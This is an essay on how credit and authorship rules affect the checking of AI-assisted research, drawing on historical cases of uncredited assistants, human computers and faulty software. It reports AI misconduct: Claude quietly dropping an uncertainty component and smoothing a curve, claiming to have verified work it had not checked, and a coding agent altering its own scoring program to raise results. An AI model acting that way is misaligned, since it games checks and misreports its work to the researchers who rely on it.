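# How credit norms shape which AI-assisted research gets scrutinised

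## Authorship, credit and the checks that come with them

A credit norm is a convention about whom or what researchers name for a piece of work, and in what role. Journals and preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review) have adopted nearly the same norm for AI. They treat it as a tool that cannot be an author, and they hold the human authors responsible for everything the AI did.

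In December 2025 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz gave Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, a calculation of the sort he gives second-year graduate students. It concerned the debris of electron-positron collisions, at a point where the standard approximations break down. A student who did that work would expect to be listed as an author. In *Vibe physics*, an account of the project on Anthropic's website, Schwartz recalls wanting to make Claude an author, but the preprint server arXiv forbids it. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), therefore lists Schwartz as its only author. A separate line on the title page names Claude Opus 4.5 as "AI research assistant", and the abstract credits Claude with all the calculations, the numerical analysis and the preparation of the manuscript. Other authors mention such help in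 the acknowledgements or not at all.

People named on a byline get credit, but they also face questions from editors, and their names stay on the record if the paper turns out to be wrong. Keeping AI off the byline may therefore also keep its part of the work from being scrutinised by anyone other than the people who produced the research. Critics have made the same complaint about the treatment of laboratory technicians and computing staff.

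In Schwartz's project, Claude dropped one component of an uncertainty estimate because it was too large, then smoothed the resulting curve. The whole paper also relied on a wrong formula, carried over from a different physical system. Schwartz caught both errors, though the second took him hours to pin down. But he was checking his own paper, and a less expert or less patient author might have sent it out with the errors still in it.

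### Names, roles and responsibility

The most widely copied definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* has four criteria, and an author should meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for its intellectual content;
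- approving the version that the journal will publish;
- agreeing to answer for all of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

Everyone who meets the four criteria should be on the byline. The committee adds that senior researchers should not keep a colleague who meets the first criterion off the byline by denying them the chance to draft or approve the text. People who don't meet all four criteria go in the acknowledgements, with a note of what they did, such as collecting data or caring for patients. The corresponding author should get their written permission, because readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement.

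A byline does not tell readers who did what, so many journals also print a contribution statement. Stating each participant's work separately from who counts as an author is called contributorship. The statements usually take their terms from *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022), a standard from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO). Seven of its fourteen roles concern the research itself (conceptualization, methodology, software, investigation, formal analysis, validation and data curation), four concern running and supplying it (supervision, project administration, funding acquisition and resources), and three concern the paper (writing the original draft, reviewing and editing it, and visualization). In *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, NISO presents the list as a complement to authorship.

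AI fits this scheme in two incompatible ways. Most of the roles are defined as activities. If Claude is credited for the activities it performed, its share of the physics paper covers formal analysis, software, visualization and the original draft, while Schwartz's covers conceptualization, supervision and validation. But the "resources" role includes supplying instrumentation, computing resources and other analysis tools. If Claude counts as one of these resources, the credit goes to the human who brought it to the project.

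Some journals also ask for a guarantor, a named person who vouches for the whole work. ICMJE's criteria do not provide for one, but they make every author accountable for the whole work and expect each to know which co-author is responsible for which part. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* explicitly extends this duty to parts of the work in which the author had no personal involvement. That wording does not mention AI, but it would cover a calculation by an AI model.

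### The rules on AI

On 13 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, held that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work (COPE, 2023). They also cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences, because they have no legal standing. Authors who use AI to write, to make images or to collect and analyse data must state in the methods section, or a similar one, which tool they used and how. They are liable for any breach of publication ethics, including in the parts a tool produced.

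ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that authors should not list AI as an author or cite it as one, and that anyone who uses it should disclose the tool and the purpose. Authors should disclose help with writing in the acknowledgements, and use in data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failure to disclose may require correction and may in some circumstances count as misconduct. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors about AI and to bear in mind that some will not admit to using it. Other journals put disclosures in different places. JAMA's guidance of August 2026, as summarised in RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), requires specific disclosure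 in the acknowledgements.

COPE and ICMJE both base the ban on accountability. Neither argues that AI contributes too little for authorship, and some researchers now think it contributes enough. In *Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets*, Bray, Dolmen and colleagues (2026) write that they would have invited a human who made Claude's mathematical suggestions to be a co-author. They add that a younger researcher would probably have accepted and a senior one might have declined, since the help was "appreciated, but not decisive". Papers have no fixed place for reporting what AI did. Claude appears in an appendix to this one, while *Geometry of the Atomic Condition* (2026), another mathematics paper, puts the information under "Tool and computational resource disclosure", although Claude generated the first version of an entire section after several weeks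 of guidance and discussion.

AI can do large amounts of research work, most visibly in mathematics and theoretical physics. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (Harvard Society of Fellows, 2026) describes how ChatGPT, after 12 hours of processing, solved a particle physics problem that had stumped Andy Strominger and his collaborators. In *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research*, Kuan (2026) had Claude write a whole mathematics paper of the standard advanced undergraduates reach in an eight-week summer programme. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a series of mathematics papers, including a proof of the Penrose conjecture about the mass of black holes, and Bray and colleagues complained of the "massive checking" it left to others.

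### What an author faces and what an instrument faces

If AI is a tool, scientists can be expected to check it as they check instruments. The table compares the two kinds of checks. Its last column describes an AI model that researchers use in a study under the rules above.

| Check | What it involves | Does it reach the AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| **On an author** | | |
| Conflict-of-interest declaration | Authors state ties that might bias them | No |
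| Identity | A name leads to one real person | No |
| Duty to answer queries | Authors respond to editors and critics | Only through the human authors |
| Misconduct proceedings | An institution investigates a person's conduct | Only through people who used the model |
| Retraction record | A retraction stays linked to the authors' names | No, though it reaches the paper |
| Reputation | Colleagues remember whose work held up | Loosely |
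| **On an instrument** | | |
| Calibration | Users compare readings with a known standard | Neither COPE nor ICMJE requires it |
| Validation | Users show that it works for the purpose at hand | Sometimes |
| Version record | Authors state the exact model and software | At some journals |
| Recall | The maker reports a fault and users recheck their results | Neither COPE nor ICMJE provides for it |

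Several of the checks on authors assume that the author is a person. ORCID's *Terms of use*, which govern the main registry of researcher identifiers, define a record as being about "a specific individual". Conflict-of-interest forms are also designed for people, so they reveal an AI developer's stake in a result only if one of the human authors has a tie to that developer to declare.

At least formally, human authors have much the same duty to answer queries when they use AI. ICMJE wants the corresponding author to remain available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for data. Since January, ICMJE (2026) has also said that all authors should be able to review the data, and that editors may ask which of them took part in the analysis. If a model ran the analysis, the answer could be that none of them did.

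Misconduct proceedings only partly fit the idea that scrutiny follows the byline. The Office of Research Integrity (2025) administers the US rule for research with Public Health Service funding, and the current version applies to allegations that institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026. The rule covers technicians, students and volunteers as well as authors, so it still applies to a technician who is left off a paper. A finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, committed "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", and proof on the balance of the evidence. Code of Federal Regulations' *Respondent* (2024) defines the accused as an "individual".

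Suppose the doctored uncertainty plot had come from a project with that funding. A student who knowingly left out a component to make the plot look better, and reported the result, could be charged with falsification, which includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. When a model does the same thing, a charge is possible only if a human knew or was reckless. An author who passed the plot on in honest error has not committed misconduct, so there is no one to charge.

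Retraction does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Under COPE's newer guidelines, as Library Learning Space (2025) reported, journals should retract work when accountability is uncertain or when they identify misrepresentation, including undisclosed use of AI. The model's contribution is then retracted with the rest of the paper, but the retraction stays on the human authors' records. Reputation applies to models a little better. Schwartz published a list of Claude's faults, including that it "says 'verified' when it hasn't actually checked", which can warn other users. But models change quickly. Schwartz's January paper used Opus 4.5, and by July *Geometry of the Atomic Condition* listed Opus 5 and Fable 5, so one version's record may be a poor guide to the next.

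The checks on instruments mostly do not yet make up the difference, even though the rules class AI as a tool. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (November 2026) tested one use of Claude Code but not another. In the study, Claude Code graded handwritten exams from 60 students on 22 April and regraded 15 of them a week later to test consistency, and an instructor reviewed every grade report. The author also used Claude Code to help write the manuscript. For that use, the paper includes no test, only a statement that the author reviewed every output and a comparison with reference managers, statistical packages and grammar checkers. This seems proportionate for editing prose, but less so for an analysis on which the findings depend. Yet for such an analysis ICMJE asks for little more than a description in the methods and careful review by the authors.

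Rules on recording which version of an AI tool was used are further along. ICMJE's AI section asks which tool authors used, but not which version. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the Philippine ear, nose and throat surgery journal PJOHNS, asks for the tool and its version, the full prompt behind any research result, and the date and time of the query. In *From policing authors to stewarding science*, Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point to the GAMER Statement, a reporting guideline for medical research with items on the tool's specifications and role, the prompts, and how authors verified the output. Their review of policies at 11 medical journals, plus COPE and ICMJE, found that the rules concentrate on AI-generated text and leave AI-assisted data analysis under-regulated. They chose the journals by judgement and do not present them as representative.

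STM's *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* announces a joint effort by that publishers' association, COPE and two international science bodies that may produce a common format. Without version records, a developer that found a fault in one release could not tell from most papers whether their authors had used it, so a recall would be hard to carry out. Even a good format would depend on authors filling it in, and far fewer disclose AI use than report it in surveys.

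### Three positions and four questions

People disagree on the remedy. On the instrument view, AI is a research tool for which human authors are fully responsible, so the present rule is right. Others would name the AI, either as an author or as a contributor with stated tasks. There is also a case for making checks independent of credit. Researchers would keep a provenance record of the models and versions, prompts, code, data, runs and human changes behind a result, and others would test the result regardless of whose name was on it.

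Choosing between them depends on whether disclosing AI use changes which papers people examine, which checks find the errors that AI makes, and who is accountable when AI-assisted research is wrong. It also depends on what happens inside companies, where AI may carry out research that never has a byline.

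## How uncredited assistants, human computers and software were checked

Scientists have relied for centuries on people their publications did not name as authors. Some of the history of laboratories and observatories shows that leaving someone off the byline can weaken the checks on that person's work. In several of the best-documented cases, though, an employer scrutinised uncredited staff more closely than most readers ever scrutinise an author.

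### Boyle's assistants and Boyle's witnesses

Robert Boyle's air-pump experiments of the late 1650s and 1660s helped set the conventions of experimental reporting. Running the pump was hard manual work. A glass vessel of about 30 quarts sat above a brass cylinder. An operator wound a piston down the cylinder with a rack and pinion, worked two valves to expel the air, and repeated this until the piston would hardly move. Someone also had to seal every joint against leaks.

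Boyle employed assistants for much of his experimental work but seldom named them in print. Shapin (1989), in *The Invisible Technician*, attributed this to their position as paid servants. Gentlemen of the time thought that a person who took wages and orders could not speak freely, so an assistant's word added little to a report. Boyle owned the laboratory, gave the orders and answered for the results, so he was considered the author even of observations his assistants had made. His writings mention assistants mainly when something failed, for instance when a vessel broke or a helper's carelessness spoiled a trial.

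Denis Papin, a French physician who worked for Boyle in the 1670s, is the main exception. Boyle acknowledged in print that Papin had carried out a late series of air-pump experiments, devised some of the apparatus and written much of the account. The book still appeared under Boyle's name. Papin would have a strong claim to authorship under ICMJE's criteria.

Boyle did name some of his witnesses. In *Pump and Circumstance*, Shapin (1984) describes how Boyle collected witnesses because he held that a trial seen by only one person did not establish a matter of fact. Boyle compared this with the law, which required two witnesses for a murder conviction. Fellows of the Royal Society watched the pump working in their ordinary meeting rooms. Robert Hooke, who had largely built it, wanted some of those present to sign a register of what they saw. For the trial from which Boyle hoped to learn most,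 he named three mathematicians, Wallis, Ward and Wren, as "judicious and illustrious witnesses". He chose them for their standing and competence, and their names served much as a guarantor's does today.

These witnesses could vouch for a demonstration, but they could say much less about the readings that assistants took when no visitors were present. Boyle published his procedures in detail so that others would build a pump and repeat the work, but few did because the pump was expensive and unreliable. Seven years after the first trials, he had heard of only one or two other working pumps, and in the mid-1670s he still knew of very few new experiments.

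Boyle was therefore the only check on most of his assistants' work. Readers learned of a mistake only if he chose to mention it. His laboratory fits the critics' complaint better than any of the later cases. Because Boyle attributed errors to his assistants and successes to himself, nobody can use his books to work out how reliable the assistants were.

### Kinnebrook's eight-tenths of a second

At the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, did the same work as his assistant, David Kinnebrook, so their results were easy to compare. In January 1796 Maskelyne dismissed Kinnebrook, aged 24, for recording the movements of stars too late. Mollon and Perkins (1996) investigated the dismissal in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*, using the observatory's manuscripts and Kinnebrook's letters home.

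The observer had to time when a star crossed the north-south line. The telescope had five vertical wires in its field of view, and a clock beside it ticked once a second. As the star neared a wire, the observer counted ticks and noted the star's distance from the wire at the last tick before it crossed and at the next tick after. If the first distance was *a* and the second *b*, the star had crossed *a*/(*a* + *b*) of a second after the earlier tick. The observer did this at all five wires and averaged the results. Maskelyne thought the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second.

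Kinnebrook's times for star crossings differed from Maskelyne's by eight-tenths of a second. Observers set the Greenwich clock by these crossings, and longitude estimates depended on the clock, so an error that large mattered beyond the observatory. Maskelyne wrote that Kinnebrook, his assistant, had been making the error for "a considerable time" before Maskelyne noticed it. He could not believe that anyone using the approved method would make such mistakes, and supposed that Kinnebrook had fallen into a confused method of his own.

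Maskelyne published this explanation in the observatory's printed observations in 1799. As in Boyle's books, the assistant gets the most attention where his work failed. But his employer found the failure by comparing one man's readings with another's.

The comparison could not show which of them was right, because Maskelyne took his own times as the standard and no independent measure of the true times survives. Mollon and Perkins therefore tested each man's readings for internal consistency. A star crosses evenly spaced wires at a steady rate, so the four intervals in a set of five readings should be nearly equal, and their scatter measures the observer's unsteadiness. The median scatter was 269 milliseconds for Maskelyne in May 1794. For Kinnebrook it was 353 milliseconds that October and 461 a year later. Mollon and Perkins also checked the last digit of each reading, the tenths of a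 second, which should be spread evenly from 0 to 9. Both men favoured some digits, but by late 1795 Kinnebrook was rounding most of his entries and seldom estimated to the nearest tenth.

So he was a poor observer and was getting worse. Mollon and Perkins call this a sound pretext for his dismissal but doubt that it was the real reason. Kinnebrook's letters show that his relationship with Maskelyne was awkward from the start. Maskelyne rebuked him for breaking equipment and was displeased when he wrote to the astronomer William Herschel about a comet. In the winter of 1795–96 Maskelyne was also pressing him to consider marrying a friend's niece, a Mrs Wilkinson. On 10 January Kinnebrook reported replying that his father advised him to stay single, and within a fortnight he had lost his job.

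The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel came across the story in an 1816 history of the observatory. He reasoned that Kinnebrook must have wanted to bring his times into line with Maskelyne's, so a gap that persisted had to be involuntary. He tested the idea on experienced colleagues. According to the notes to Hoffmann (2007), *Constant differences*, a history of the episode, Walbeck timed stars on average 1.041 seconds later than Bessel did, and Argelander 1.22 seconds later. Both gaps were wider than the one for which Kinnebrook had lost his post. Bessel told a third colleague that he himself certainly did not observe correctly, and that at least two of the other three did not either.

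Astronomers came to call the difference between two observers the "personal equation", though Hoffmann points out that Bessel never used the phrase. Once they had measured the difference, they could subtract it. They had seen it as a subordinate's bad habit, but they began to treat it as a quantity that every observer, including the director, had.

Historians disagree about how much extra supervision followed. Schaffer (1988), in *Astronomers Mark Time*, argues that the managers of the great observatories responded to the problem with "vigilant surveillance of subordinate observers", a stricter division of labour and machines that took over part of the observing. Hoffmann replies that Bessel's finding did not at first lead to permanent controls. Astronomers had simpler remedies, such as not changing observers in the middle of a series. Hoffmann identified twelve measurements of personal differences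 made between 1823 and 1832, only four of them part of regular astronomical work. The two accounts may describe different stages, with surveillance introduced as observatories grew. In both accounts, the people who did the checking worked inside the observatories.

### Two computers and a comparer

Maskelyne still trusted Kinnebrook enough to employ him in 1801 and 1802 as a computer, which then meant a person who did calculations for pay. Kinnebrook worked at home on the *Nautical Almanac*, an annual book of astronomical tables that let sailors find their longitude from the Moon. In a 2005 talk to the Computer Conservation Society, *Eighteenth Century Computers*, the historian Mary Croarken explained how Maskelyne organised the work.

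With the tables, a navigator could work out a longitude from the Moon in about 30 minutes instead of over four hours. To produce a single entry, a human computer might look up 12 figures in other tables and carry out 14 arithmetical operations, then repeat this for every day of the year. In the worst case, one wrong digit could make a ship's calculated position wrong by 60 miles.

Maskelyne assigned each month's tables to two computers, who worked separately from the same books and written rules. Each sent the finished tables to Greenwich, and Maskelyne passed them to a third person, the comparer. For the Moon's position, one computer calculated the noon values and the other, the "anti-computer", calculated the midnight values. The comparer merged the two lists, subtracted each entry from the next, and repeated this on the results, for six rounds in all.

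The method works because the Moon's position changes smoothly, so in a correct table the sixth differences are small and regular. Repeated subtraction magnifies an isolated slip by up to 20 times. If one computer is always off by the same amount, the merged list zigzags between noon and midnight, and the sixth differences magnify the offset 32 times. The method would miss an error that both computers shared, such as one caused by a fault in the rules, because the merged list would still be smooth. The comparer therefore also worked out some typical values independently. Once a year Maskelyne compared the almanac with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des Temps*, and published any corrections needed, though the French list of errors was usually longer.

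In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchens, a Cornish vicar, noticed that two computers had sent in tables that were too alike. Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins lived in London, went to the same coffee house and had been copying from each other. Maskelyne dismissed them both and demanded payment for the extra work they had caused Hitchens. From then on Maskelyne tried to give each month's calculations to two people who lived far apart, because duplicate calculations were worth paying for only if they were independent.

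The system did not depend on knowing who had done the sums. For years Maskelyne's accounts recorded payments to John Edwards, a clergyman in Ludlow. When Edwards died in 1784, it emerged that his wife Mary had been doing the calculations all along. Maskelyne kept sending work to the same address, and her name replaced his in the accounts. Mary Edwards computed for the almanac for over 40 years. Her early work was paid for under her husband's name, but it had still gone through the comparer like everyone else's. According to *Mary Edwards* (Croarken, 2003), she was the only woman among the 35 computers the almanac employed between 1765 and 1811.

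Human computers later worked under closer supervision. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, compares Maskelyne's network to cottage weaving, in which families worked at home to a set pattern. In 1831 the government's almanac work moved into a London office under its own superintendent. William Dunkin, the only computer from the old network to make the move, regretted his lost independence for the rest of his life. His son Edwin started at the Greenwich observatory in 1838, aged 17, in a room where a principal computer oversaw everyone's entries on printed forms. His first day ran from eight in the morning to eight at night. Not everyone in such jobs stayed obscure, and Edwin Dunkin later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

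### Programmers in the acknowledgements

By the 1970s, machines had replaced human computers in research, and the uncredited people were often the programmers. The best count of them comes from *Illuminating Women's Hidden Contribution to Historical Theoretical Population Genetics*, by Dung, López and colleagues (*Genetics*, 2019). The project began when two biologists, Emilia Huerta-Sánchez and Rori Rohlfs, saw *Hidden Figures*, a film about black women who worked as mathematicians at NASA. They already knew of one programmer, Jennifer Smith, from an old paper's acknowledgements, and wondered how many more there were.

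A team of students recorded every author and every person acknowledged in articles that the journal *Theoretical Population Biology* published between 1970 and 1990, and sorted them by gender, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2019). They then picked out the acknowledged programmers, who were thanked for writing or running programs but not listed as authors. In the 1970s, women made up 59 per cent of the acknowledged programmers and 7 per cent of the authors, according to Nextgov's *The History of Women in Science Is Hidden in Plain Sight* (2019). Some of the women were acknowledged in several papers but never appeared on a byline. Acknowledged programmers became rarer over the two decades, as programming became a more male occupation and authors did more of it themselves.

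This evidence comes from only one journal, and the gender gap among authors has causes other than the treatment of programmers. But Huerta-Sánchez said in Brown University's *New study reveals the ‘Hidden Figures’ of computational biology* (2019) that the journal was probably not unusual. In the team's interviews, researchers from the period said it was common not to consider female programmers and numerical analysts for authorship. The count may also be too low, because it leaves out anyone the authors forgot to thank.

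This is strong evidence that status as well as contribution affected who was treated as an author and who as a helper. The team neither reran old programs nor compared corrections to papers that acknowledged programmers with corrections to papers whose authors wrote their own code, so the study provides no evidence about mistakes. The acknowledgements also do not show whether a programmer's supervisor tested every routine or none. The only possible inference about checking is that a reader who doubted a computed table would have written to the authors, some of whom may not have been able to explain the program.

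### A home-made program and a standard package

Two well-known faults show what happened when software did the uncredited work. In the first, hardly anyone outside one laboratory could have seen the program.

Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, worked out the shapes of proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. Some of these proteins help bacteria and tumours resist drugs. Chang's group fired X-rays at crystals of a protein, software turned the pattern of scattered X-rays into a map of the protein's electrons, and the group fitted a model of the molecule to that map. The group published its first such structure, of a bacterial protein called MsbA, in *Science* in 2001.

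In September 2006 Swiss researchers published the structure of a related protein in *Nature*, and it conflicted with the one Chang's group had published. *A Scientist's Nightmare* (Miller, 2006), in *Science*, reported that Chang investigated and found that a home-made data-analysis program had flipped two columns of data, which inverted the electron map. The group had fitted its model to the inverted map and had then used the same program on other proteins. That December Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) published a six-author retraction in *Science*, and the group retracted five papers in all.

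The fault had lasted about five years. The Scientist reported that some structural biologists had been suspicious earlier, but their suspicions do not seem to have led anyone to the program. Peer reviewers could examine the finished structure and the description of the method, but neither would reveal two swapped columns. A second structure, from a group that had not used the program, exposed the fault, much as a second computer's tables exposed errors in the first's.

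The affected papers were fairly easy to trace, because only one group had used the program and its members knew where. The consequences were harder to trace, because other scientists had cited the five papers 729 times by then. Chang apologised to those who had used the structures "to come up with results that are incorrect". The program had no byline and no maker's name, so all the blame went to the scientists who had relied on it. Under the instrument view, that is where the blame belongs, but placing it there did not bring the fault to light any sooner.

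The second case involved some of the most widely used and openly credited software in science. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain. Researchers often decide which changes are real by using cluster inference, in which the software keeps every block whose signal passes a threshold, joins neighbouring blocks into clusters, and tests whether each cluster is too large to be due to chance. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson measured how often the standard packages got this wrong.

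The 2016 paper "Cluster failure" tested fMRI software by analysing publicly available brain scans of people at rest as if they had been carrying out a task. Because there was no task, any effect the software found across a group was a false positive. With the usual settings, that should happen in 5 per cent of analyses, but for cluster inference the rate reached up to 70 per cent. One package, AFNI, had contained a programming error for 15 years, which its developers corrected in 2015 while the tests were still under way.

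Most of the trouble came from a mathematical approximation rather than a bug. The packages used it to estimate the size of chance clusters, and it breaks down when the first threshold is low. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who develop the rival package SPM, accepted in their defence that cluster inference was invalid with a low threshold, but insisted that it failed only then and that the failure was already well known. Tests on the height of a signal, rather than the size of a cluster, had passed. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, a commentary on the 2016 paper, added that the results depended heavily on a setting the paper had not discussed, the resolution to which the software resamples each scan. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, answered the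 critics with further tests that used more varied task designs and examined the effect of heartbeat and breathing.

Specialists may have known about the weakness, but many users did not. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, published in 2018, found that 270 of 388 studies used cluster inference. Of these, 121 used a threshold more liberal than the recommended one. Users of the FSL package mostly kept its default setting, which was ten times as liberal as the recommendation. Another 21 studies did not report a threshold.

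Those 21 are the ones nobody could trace. A reader who learns that low thresholds produce false positives can reassess a paper that gives its threshold, but not one that leaves it out. The 2016 paper at first suggested that some 40,000 studies were in doubt, but that number was soon withdrawn. No round of retractions like Chang's followed. Responsibility was spread across the developers who chose the defaults, the researchers who kept them and the reviewers who accepted them, and a paper with a low threshold might still have been right.

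The packages were highly visible. Papers named them, thousands of people used them, and their makers had published the methods and had academic reputations to protect. Yet for years, crediting the makers did not lead anyone to run a calibration test, in which the right answer is known in advance. It took such a test to show how badly the packages could fail.

### Hidden from readers, known to employers

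Work can therefore be checked even when readers do not know who did it. Sailors using the almanac did not need to know who Mary Edwards was, and her tables were checked more strictly before publication than most named authors' calculations are today. The brain-imaging packages were named but had no comparable check. Each successful check used a second result that did not depend on the first, whether it came from an anti-computer, a Swiss laboratory or scans taken without a task.

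Record-keeping also mattered. Maskelyne noted who had computed which month, so historians can still attribute the work, and Mollon and Perkins could re-examine Kinnebrook's readings after 200 years because the observatory had kept the original book. Neither record depended on a byline. Relying on surviving records introduces a bias, however, because institutions that kept good records probably also checked carefully, while a laboratory that did neither would have left little for historians to find. Greenwich therefore shows that an employer could check uncredited work well, but not that most employers did.

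Readers also depend on the employer wanting the work to be accurate. Maskelyne had good reason to want accurate tables, because errors could sink ships and would embarrass him. Other employers have gained from hiding a contributor, as drug companies did with the ghost authors who wrote up some of their trials. The companies reviewed that work carefully, and their review was part of the problem. An employer that discovered a staff member had falsified data also had some reason to keep quiet, even though misconduct rules cover staff who aren't named as authors.

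Researchers who use AI are now in the employer's position, because they can see the model's work and readers mostly cannot. Schwartz acted as a conscientious employer would when he tracked down Claude's wrong formula, but COPE and ICMJE do not require authors to obtain a second, independent calculation. Running the same model twice would be easy, but its two answers could share a mistake because they would come from a common source, which is also why Keach's and Robbins's tables shared a mistake.

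## The case for treating AI as an instrument that human authors answer for

Supporters of the instrument view hold the researcher who used an AI responsible for all of its work, because readers mostly cannot see what the AI did. They can accept that AI can do most of a project, but they argue that somebody has to answer for the result and that only people can do that.

### Questions, sanctions and blame

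Other people can question, punish and embarrass an author. An editor can ask why a paper leaves out some of the data. If the answer is dishonest, an employer can dismiss the author, and colleagues may distrust the author's work for years. Authors know this before they submit a paper, so they have a reason to check it.

A language model will also answer an editor's questions, often fluently. But it has no job to lose, and a new session has no record of the project unless someone supplies the files. Its explanation of a missing data point may be only a plausible guess.

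Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes the philosopher Ronald Giere's account of the Hubble Space Telescope. Astronomers, computers and the telescope together produce knowledge that none of them could produce alone, but Giere counted only the people as agents, because agents are those whom others can praise or blame. On that account, how much of the work the equipment did does not affect who counts as an agent. Bray and colleagues would have offered co-authorship to a human who made Claude's suggestions, and a supporter of the instrument view can agree without wanting Claude on the byline. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, argue that the roles people play are easier to see in how they design and use models than in the models' outputs.

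Putting an AI on the byline could also make the humans less accountable. When a paper is wrong, each author has an obvious motive to blame a co-author. A human co-author can object to being blamed. Nobody can discipline an AI, so an inquiry that stopped at the AI would have no consequences for anyone. Under the present rule, an author who blames the AI for a mistake also admits to missing it. That should discourage authors from using AI for work they cannot check, provided that editors and institutions act on errors.

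### A system that its makers call a tool

Some researchers hold the instrument view even about software that does most of a study. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe an AI scientist system they built at the company Sakana AI. The system uses language models to carry a study from idea to written paper with little human input.

A researcher gives the system a starting program and a second program that scores attempts to improve it. Several AI agents then work in parallel. In each cycle, one agent proposes a hypothesis and a rubric, which lists the conditions a proper test must meet. Another agent writes and runs the code. Afterwards the system removes components of the best program one at a time to see which matter, then writes a manuscript that links its claims to the files behind them.

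Lange and colleagues used an early version of the system to study error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. People chose the topic, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. The system extended the technique from two categories to many, and reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7 per cent on a standard set of small photographs. The researchers then moved the best version of the technique to simulated robot control and a video game, where the system adapted it further.

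Before submitting the paper, the researchers checked the code against the hypotheses, the tables against the code's output, and each reference against the claim it was cited for. They removed several citations that did not support the text and added some that the system had missed, including the original source for error diffusion. They also added statistical tests, and changed the claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that it "performs on par". About nine-tenths of the generated text remained after these edits. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk, although one of the three reviewers leaned towards rejection.

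Lange and colleagues still describe this as human researchers using the system "as a tool". They write that the human authors "remain responsible for its methods, claims, authorship, and disclosure". The corrected claim is a good example of what proponents of the instrument view hope for, since the people who would have had to defend the original claim found that the evidence was too weak.

Taking responsibility also limited how much Lange and colleagues submitted. They sent only the error diffusion paper for outside review. In a separate comparison, the system carried out 70 research campaigns, each ending in a manuscript, and the team kept those manuscripts for internal evaluation, though less careful users could have submitted far more.

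Another of their experiments shows how easily an author who reads only the results could vouch in good faith for an inflated score. One coding agent, Pi, was asked to improve the training of a language model on mathematics problems, but in two of three runs it changed the scoring instead. The original procedure allowed a single attempt at each problem, while the altered one took the most common of several answers, which raised the score without improving the training. The instructions did not say that the scoring must stay fixed. Neither the scoring program nor the rubrics flagged the change, and the researchers found it only when they audited the programs by hand.

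### Whom scientists trust when they use an instrument

The instrument view assumes that a person can answer for what an AI did. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible when nobody can follow how the AI reached its result.

The debate starts from collaboration between people. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that members of a research team cannot check everything their colleagues do, because they lack the time and often the expertise. A biologist, for example, may have to accept a statistician's model without being able to judge it. Hardwig concluded that much scientific knowledge rests on the trustworthiness of the people who produce it.

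Trust here means more than reliance. In the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction, a person can betray our trust, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A climber relies on a rope, which might snap, but trusts the partner who claims to have inspected it, and who might be lying. Scientists similarly trust colleagues not to invent data or steal ideas, and to make acceptable judgements, such as how much risk of a false alarm to tolerate. Training, record-keeping and peer review limit the need for trust, but they also depend on people carrying them out honestly.

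Instruments fit into this picture through the people behind them. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers, and a scientist who uses an unfamiliar instrument trusts its designers. Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement. The argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists depend on work they cannot check, so they have to trust those who did it.
2. They can trust, in this sense, only agents who can take responsibility for their actions, and instruments are not such agents.
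3. Relying on an instrument that one does not understand is acceptable when some trusted person understands it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Nobody can take full responsibility for an instrument without understanding how it works.
5. Nobody, including the developers, can fully understand how many AI applications reach their results.
6. For those applications, therefore, there is no suitable person to trust, and scientists rely on them blindly.

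Premise 5 concerns epistemic opacity, the condition in which no one can follow every step that led a system to its output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished ordinary opacity, which a person can overcome by learning, from essential opacity, which no human can overcome because the process is too fast and complex. Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. With the patch in view, a classifier would label almost any scene a toaster, for reasons that were not entirely clear.

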